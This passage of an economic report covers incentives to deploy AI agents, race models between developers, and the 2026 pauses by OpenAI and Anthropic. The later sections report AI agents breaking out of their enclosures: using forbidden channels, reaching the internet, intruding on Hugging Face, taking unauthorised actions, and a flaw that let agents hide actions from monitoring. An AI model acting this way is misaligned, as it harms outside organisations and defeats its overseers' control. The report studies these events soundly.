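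With these payoffs, mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of destruction is above 45 per cent. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which would leave both sides racing. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction were ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. Each side would still do better to build once the other had started, though, unless the chance of destruction were above 90 per cent. A side that holds back therefore needs a way to know that its rival is doing the same.

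Grace also describes a case in which one side does better by being careful even though its rival is not. The rival puts all its effort into speed, while the careful side can do safety research that is half as useful to the rival as to itself. An unsafe system has a 7 per cent chance of destroying the world. In her model, the careful side should work only on safety, even though this leaves it no chance of finishing first, because making the rival's system safer is worth more than a chance to win. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace stresses that small changes in numbers like these can reverse it.

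## How much planning systems earn, and in which uses

All these calculations depend on how much AI is worth, which so far differs for sellers and buyers. A developer gains as soon as a customer pays for an agent, but the customer gains only if the agent's work is worth more than its price and the effort of using it. Developers can therefore have a strong incentive to deploy well before most of their customers profit.

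### Software

Coding agents such as Claude Code replace hours of a programmer's editing and testing, and sometimes they replace a product the company would otherwise have bought.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

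AI accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Developers gained about 12 per cent when they started and the rest as they used the tools more.

The size of the gain is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, and productive developers may use it more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But they consider their results an upper bound for the industry, since this company set no spending limits and had a lot of new code. In code repositories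 started before 2022, the gain was only about 12 per cent and may have been due to chance.

The company's bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If the 1.46 estimate is right, roughly 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests exist because of AI, and each cost about $61 in Claude Code fees. If a programmer costs the company $15,000 a month, about 6 per cent more useful work would cover the bill. At that cost the company has probably gained, but a count of pull requests can't prove it because it doesn't measure how useful the changes were.

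The fees also leave out the added work for reviewers. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Gwern predicted this pressure on human review. The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure would miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain.

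### From code to finished products

Much of the extra code never reaches a user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

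| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase in commits came from tools that keep a person closely involved. Autocomplete raised commits by 40 per cent, and adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent. Adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent, which is only about a sixth more commits than with the other tools. The agents that work alone are the newest, so their share of the increase may grow.

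Demirer and colleagues explain the fall from one stage to the next with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's work. With equal weights, an assumption made here for simplicity, a single stage looks like this:

**output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

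A is the material from the AI and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Even if A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 per cent.

The same formula supports Gwern's argument that faster programs increase the reward for automating review. At the start, 10 per cent more human effort would raise output by about 4.5 per cent. Once code is practically free, the same increase would raise output by 10 per cent.

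Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications since mid-2025 on most of the four marketplaces they studied (Apple, Google Play, Chrome and SourceForge), but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen on any of them. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The data also don't cover software that companies build for themselves, where agents may be saving the most money.

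Randomised experiments would give better evidence of cause and effect, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, AI made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower. When METR repeated the trial, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, since the developers who gained most from AI were the most likely to refuse. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have kept others away. Still, the refusals are evidence of demand, since developers value these tools enough to turn down paid work without them, whether or not their employers earn more as a result.

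### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies use agents to write the code for new models and to run experiments. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic told prospective investors that its Claude models wrote 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September 2026. It also said that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and 45 times as much code could mean a much smaller increase in research. On GitHub, 17 times as many lines of code came with 1.3 times as many releases. OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene in over half of its agents' longer successful tasks, which is another reason to treat Anthropic's figures with caution.

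*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some outside evidence from the code repositories of 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17 per cent of pull requests carried traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because AI use doesn't always leave traces. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces, and the median gap in review rates between these and the pull requests with traces was 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. But for "fleet operators", contributors with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

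Agents that an AI lab uses internally bring in no money directly. They are valuable because they help the lab produce a better model sooner, which customer counts don't measure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If so, developers may be less willing to give up internal use than any other form of deployment.

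### Customer service and office work

An AI customer service agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund or sends a replacement. Office agents fill in forms, chase unpaid invoices and collect information for reports. They do work that employees or outside contractors would otherwise spend time on.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which is close to Carlsmith's definition of a planner. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said they were scaling agents (using them beyond trials) in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's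 earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

These two figures describe different groups, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. Smaller organisations made up almost two thirds of the sample, and the share of them scaling agents stayed at about 22 per cent. Weighting the two groups by their size in the 2026 sample gives an overall rise from about 24 to 29 per cent. That increase could easily leave the earnings figure unchanged, especially if the new users had only just finished their trials. However, the share reporting large gains (at least 5 per cent of earnings due to AI) also stayed at about 6 per cent.

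Agents were most common in information technology, where 12 per cent of respondents were scaling them, followed by knowledge management at 11 per cent and software engineering at 10 per cent. The share was below 10 per cent in service operations and lowest in manufacturing, at 3 per cent. Reported savings, which cover AI of every kind, didn't follow the same order. About 38 per cent of those who used AI in service operations said it had cut costs there. Manufacturing was among the three functions where AI users most often reported lower costs, and knowledge management was where they reported them least often. Many of the savings therefore probably come from AI that doesn't plan, as Drexler would expect.

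McKinsey's online survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. It relies on one employee's impression of each organisation rather than the organisation's accounts, and McKinsey has a stake in the results because it sells advice on adopting AI. The results are useful for tracking change from year to year, but they can't show that agents caused any of that change.

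Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI of all kinds. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Agents were not widely available for much of that time, so the result is better evidence about chatbots than about planning systems.

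Small firms appear to be more enthusiastic. *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that frequent users estimated savings equal to 16 per cent of revenue, because AI did work they would have paid outsiders to do. The same firms estimated that they lost 7 per cent of revenue because their own customers used AI instead of hiring them. Both figures are the owners' guesses, but they show that a firm's savings from AI can reduce the revenue of businesses it would otherwise have hired.

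### Science, security testing and buying

In science, agents search the literature, propose hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse the results. They take over some of the work of research assistants and may try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Yang and colleagues describe Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that looks for drug candidates, and Google's Co-Scientist, which sets competing hypotheses against each other and has suggested new uses for existing drugs. They also cite a report that the drug company Moderna has more than 750 agentic applications in its research and development.

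The number of applications doesn't show how many medicines will result, and a drug candidate earns nothing until it has passed trials that take years. Drug companies still expect a return. Tinkoff and colleagues found that respondents in pharmaceuticals and medical products were among the most likely to expect higher spending on AI in the coming year. But much of the benefit, as with a new vaccine, would go to patients rather than to the companies, so private incentives could more easily be too weak in science than in any other use.

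Security-testing agents look for ways to break into a computer system so that its owner can block them before an attacker uses them. They replace specialists whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can get into a real company's systems, but it doesn't show how much security-testing agents earn.

The value of such testing is hard to observe because it comes from preventing attacks. If an agent halved a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million loss, it would be worth $100,000 a year, but a single company might not see the difference in its accounts for decades. Demand may still grow quickly, because attackers can use similar agents, which gives every company a reason to test its systems first.

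An agent that compares offers, negotiates and places orders for a customer saves the customer's time or a broker's fee. The time saved is a real gain, but a better price is mostly a transfer. If an agent gets $50 off a $1,000 purchase, the buyer gains $50 and the seller loses it. The seller then has a reason to use an agent too, and if the price returns to $1,000, both sides are paying agent developers for no change in price. People may also hesitate to let an agent spend their money after cases like Operator's unconfirmed purchase.

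### How widely businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau has the best evidence on how many firms use AI, because it surveys a large, nationally representative sample every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Among all businesses with employees, the share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

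The Bureau has changed its question twice, and each change breaks the series. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. This raised the figure for firms with at least 250 employees from about 12 per cent in September 2025 to about 30 per cent by February 2026, so the rise need not reflect a sudden change in behaviour. By October the figure had reached 40.7 per cent, averaged over six surveys. That month, because of an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new wording doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

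Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Since most businesses are small, the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

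The use of agents can be no higher than these figures, because the question covers every kind of AI. In the working paper, two thirds of the firms using AI relied on it only to assist people with tasks, and only 2 per cent of firms reported that it had reduced employment. So as of early 2026, most American businesses that used AI used it more like Karnofsky's tools than like autonomous planners.

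### What the sellers earn

Anthropic, which sells these systems, disclosed its finances as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator in October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports these figures from the filing. All are the company's own, except the last column, which is calculated from them.

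| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | $8.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $2.76 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $1.04 |

Citing Bloomberg, thezvi reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The revenue figure is consistent with the $33 billion for the first nine months that Mint takes from the prospectus. The margin is not corroborated in this way, and because it is "adjusted", it excludes some costs. It suggests that Anthropic has begun to make money from its operations, while most of McKinsey's respondents still see no effect on their own earnings.

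It is harder to tell how much of this comes from agents. Anthropic says that usage-based charges make up the "substantial majority" of its revenue, and that customers use Claude for coding, research, analysis and other complex work. But a company that builds a simple chatbot on Claude also pays by use, so usage-based revenue isn't the same as revenue from agents.

Agents use far more computation than a short conversation because they take many steps, which makes them attractive to a company that charges by use. At the company He and colleagues studied, Claude Code spending per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Anthropic's revenue from such a customer can therefore grow much faster than the customer's output.

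Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what ordinary users gain. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers.

Anthropic's spending commitments give it another reason to keep deploying. According to the prospectus, it has committed to about $900 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About half of that falls due by 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue continued for a full year would come to $67 billion. The company owes the money whether or not it releases its next model, so holding a model back would save little on computing while giving up sales. It could use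 some of the idle machines for research, but research brings in no revenue until it produces something the company can sell.

### Why customers keep paying

Firms that buy agents can see their profits stay flat even when the agents work well, because competition passes the savings on to their clients. Suppose ten firms each process insurance claims at a cost of $10 and charge $11. An agent reduces the cost to $6, including its own price. The first firm to use it earns $5 a claim instead of $1. As the others adopt it, they undercut each other until the price reaches $7 and each firm earns $1 again. A survey of the firms would then find no effect on earnings, even though their clients save $4 a claim.

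A firm that refuses to use the agent now loses $3 on every claim, which gives it a stronger reason to use the agent than the prospect of extra profit did. The agent's developer is also selling to all ten firms. Flat earnings are therefore weak evidence that the incentive to deploy is small. Earnings would also stay flat if agents were useless, so telling the two cases apart requires data on prices and service quality.

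Customers also need time to reorganise. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the respondents with large gains had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of electricity in factories. But successful firms may also have more money and better managers to carry out a redesign, so the redesign itself may not have caused the gains.

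One in five McKinsey respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, but 60 per cent expected their organisation to spend more on it in the coming year. And 32 per cent said they had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This saves buyers money and brings AI developers sales, at the expense of older software companies.

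Much of this spending depends on the hope of future gains. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, after reporting almost no effect in the previous three. Firms have recently forecast their use of AI quite well. TechInformed reported a US Bureau of Economic Analysis finding that just over 20 per cent of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it by then. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that expected and actual use were similarly close in the first half of 2025.

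Companies have been worse at forecasting AI's effects. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent reported a year later that it had. The Bureau also found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. If AI also fails to raise productivity as hoped, customers could cut their spending while developers still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computers.

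## Whether developers hold back when rivals do not

Debts of that size make waiting expensive for a developer, and even more so if a rival keeps going. Theorists were modelling this pressure by 2013. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work while competing for the same customers, so researchers can now compare the theoretical models with real decisions.

### A race with one winner

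*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

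In a model of a race to build AI, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting back on safety.

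Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain matches the cost, which gives

**s = µ / (e × n)**

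or complete safety if the result is above 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster. A shortcut still improves its chances as much as before.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team could overtake only by reducing its own safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning would be slightly less than s − Δ. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is higher. The smaller its lead, the more risk the leader has to take to stay in front.

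For µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability a team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how the race stands adds danger, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. A team without this knowledge sets its precautions for an average race. With five such teams, halving the enmity between them lowers the modelled chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

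Adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every shortcut adds directly to the chance of disaster. But companies that sell agents compete for years, and several can make money at the same time.

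### When being second is good enough

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, considers companies competing to stay ahead in a race with no finish line. It argues that such a race damages safety only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Often it doesn't, because a company that enters later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer.

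They describe the choice as a game in which a company either keeps up its safety work or neglects it. Keeping it up is the better choice if

**p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d**

Here p is the probability that the rival also keeps up its safety work. The company's payoff is a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. Care becomes more attractive when p, a or b rises, or when c or d falls. The companies can still compete on price and quality, since the bargain covers only safety.

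Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect its rival to stop being careful in response. Askell and colleagues warn that this may fail if AI improves so fast that a single lead is decisive. They also expect trust to be fragile, since each company's suspicion gives the other reason to be more suspicious. In 2018, OpenAI tried to ease this pressure by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

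### Two developers and a prize

An invented example shows how much depends on the cost of an accident. Two developers compete for a prize of 10. If both deploy early or both wait, they split it evenly, but if only one deploys early, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. The chance of an accident is 2 per cent if both wait, 8 per cent if one deploys early and 10 per cent if both do. An accident hurts both equally, whoever caused it. If it costs each developer 20, each expects to gain 5 − 0.02 × 20 = 4.6 when both wait.

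| | Accident costs each 20 | Accident costs each 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4.6 each | 3 each |
| One deploys early | 7.4 for it, −0.6 for the other | 1 for it, −7 for the other |
| Both deploy early | 3 each | −5 each |

When an accident costs 20, each developer does better by deploying early, whatever the other does. Both end up with 3, although both would have had 4.6 if they had waited. When an accident costs 100, a developer whose rival waits gets 3 by waiting and 1 by deploying. If the rival deploys, the developer loses 7 by waiting and 5 by deploying. It should therefore wait only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to wait.

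Deploying early is always the better choice if an accident costs less than about 67, and waiting is always better above 200. In between, the choice depends on how likely the developer thinks its rival is to wait. A smaller advantage from being first also makes waiting more attractive. If a developer that deployed alone got 6 instead of 9, waiting could make sense even at an accident cost of 20, provided the rival was more than 75 per cent likely to wait. The table leaves out harm to the public because neither developer bears it.

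### A dropped pledge and a break-in

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Anthropic had also promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten the policy to remove that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

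This change comes close to writing the formula s = Δ/e into company rules. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading developer is as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic has now said much the same about itself. The change also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

According to OpenAI, the main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face that July was a research model that it used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards in cyber-security tests. The agents communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had already seen a milder form of this behaviour in its long-running model, which often kept looking for a way around a barrier when earlier models would have stopped and gone back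 to the user.

Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models during security tests in July. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, links these events to OpenAI's decision to slow down.

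### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The two-week pause covered the latest models meant for release. OpenAI used the time to search its research environments for weaknesses and to monitor more of what its models did. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

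OpenAI put the training run on hold only partly because of the break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also mentions early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, a model then close to release, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI was therefore reacting partly to what the model might do later.

OpenAI lost time and computing power to the pause. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored, 刘 reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a model soon but said that later releases would be affected. OpenAI was under financial pressure not to fall further behind. Its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion.

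In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company in that position has a reason to cut corners, so the pause counts in OpenAI's favour. It counts for less because OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users in early September. Some commentators also suspected that a company could call a pause a safety measure when a training run had gone badly, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

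In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days and also covered internal use of those models. Neither training nor internal use involves selling a product, so OpenAI could keep selling the models it had already released.

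Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that an earlier review had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. Serious faults were found within the eleven days, but nobody outside the company has shown that they were fixed in that time.

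OpenAI also put off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI later said it needed more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use, and on 23 November it began adding a version of Sol for everyday conversation to ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore lost at most about seven weeks of sales of a newer model, plus whatever it had spent preparing GPT-6.1 Astra.

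### Amodei's proposal

In September, shortly before OpenAI's second pause, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly behaved group of more capable agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

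Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models altogether. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the problem from such weak models. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

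His plan has three steps. Each leading developer would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Last, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that a model might have to pass a checkpoint, with evidence of specific safety properties, before its developer could improve or deploy it.

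In the two-developer game, evaluators matter mostly because they could raise p, each company's confidence that the other is being careful. But they might also learn how far along each company is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is more dangerous when companies know each other's progress. An evaluator would therefore do better to publish a company's precautions and keep its progress confidential.

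Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the American nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can punish offenders. Evaluators invited in by an AI company can report a broken promise, but they cannot punish the company.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised the same access for evaluators. Amodei thought companies might need exemptions from competition law to coordinate, but Altman said they could begin without them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, also supported a slower pace. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow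 down?* reports all these responses.

Outlook India reported that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is a much smaller concession than it sounds, because holding back a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The model behind it had never been on sale.

According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed that an industry-wide slowdown was needed and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but not that it would do so for long while its rivals moved ahead. A single company that refuses to join can also undo an agreement among the others.

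Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint in an essay. A slowdown that everyone obeyed could preserve Anthropic's lead, but slowing down alone would give it away. What Anthropic did on its own is therefore better evidence of its intentions than Amodei's essay.

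### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's longest delay came before the summer's incidents. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage, and began doing so in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. But Amodei made the claim months later, in October, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned by releasing the model sooner.

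After the summer's incidents, Anthropic halted outside cyber-security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Exame reports that it also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. Other training continued, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, though it had presumably prepared the launch long before.

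On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make. He announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory in January (Associated Press, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

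He called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025.

The true cost of the delay is lower because much of the company kept working. Smaller internal research projects continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to security, monitoring and similar work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. That may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay, since those people will not be making the next model more capable.

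Anthropic also kept selling models, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November while holding back some newer ones from general release until it had better protection against misuse. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. Still, investors don't seem to have treated the six-week delay as a serious loss.

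Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm that it changed. It adds that the November announcement partly repeated earlier news, because the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. But that disclosure weakens the first objection. A company faces legal penalties for lying to investors in a prospectus, so the delay is more likely to be real.

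Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one, but Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competitors. Amodei called the 14-day rule an experiment and may lengthen it. Still, by recommending a wait four to six times as long as its own, Anthropic is behaving much like a developer in the game that would wait if it could count on its rivals.

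### Before a failure or after it

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape by its own agents, and Anthropic suspended tests and training after similar trouble. The decisions about Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra were different, because Anthropic held back Mythos five months before the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, before any customer could use it. The November delay is harder to classify. Amodei may be right that no particular incident caused it, but two months earlier he had cited the July break-in as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

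Developers have therefore held back despite competition, though competition seems to have limited how long they do so. Apart from Mythos, the delays ran from 11 days to about seven weeks, in an industry where a lead of a few months is normal. None of the delays took a company out of the market, and rivals kept releasing products during each one.

It also makes sense that companies hold back after a visible failure. In the two-developer game, a widely known break-in can raise each developer's estimate of the harm an accident would do, perhaps from 20 towards 100. Each developer also knows that its rival has seen the same evidence, which raises trust. The July break-in had both effects without hurting anyone and with minimal economic damage, but the next warning may do more harm.

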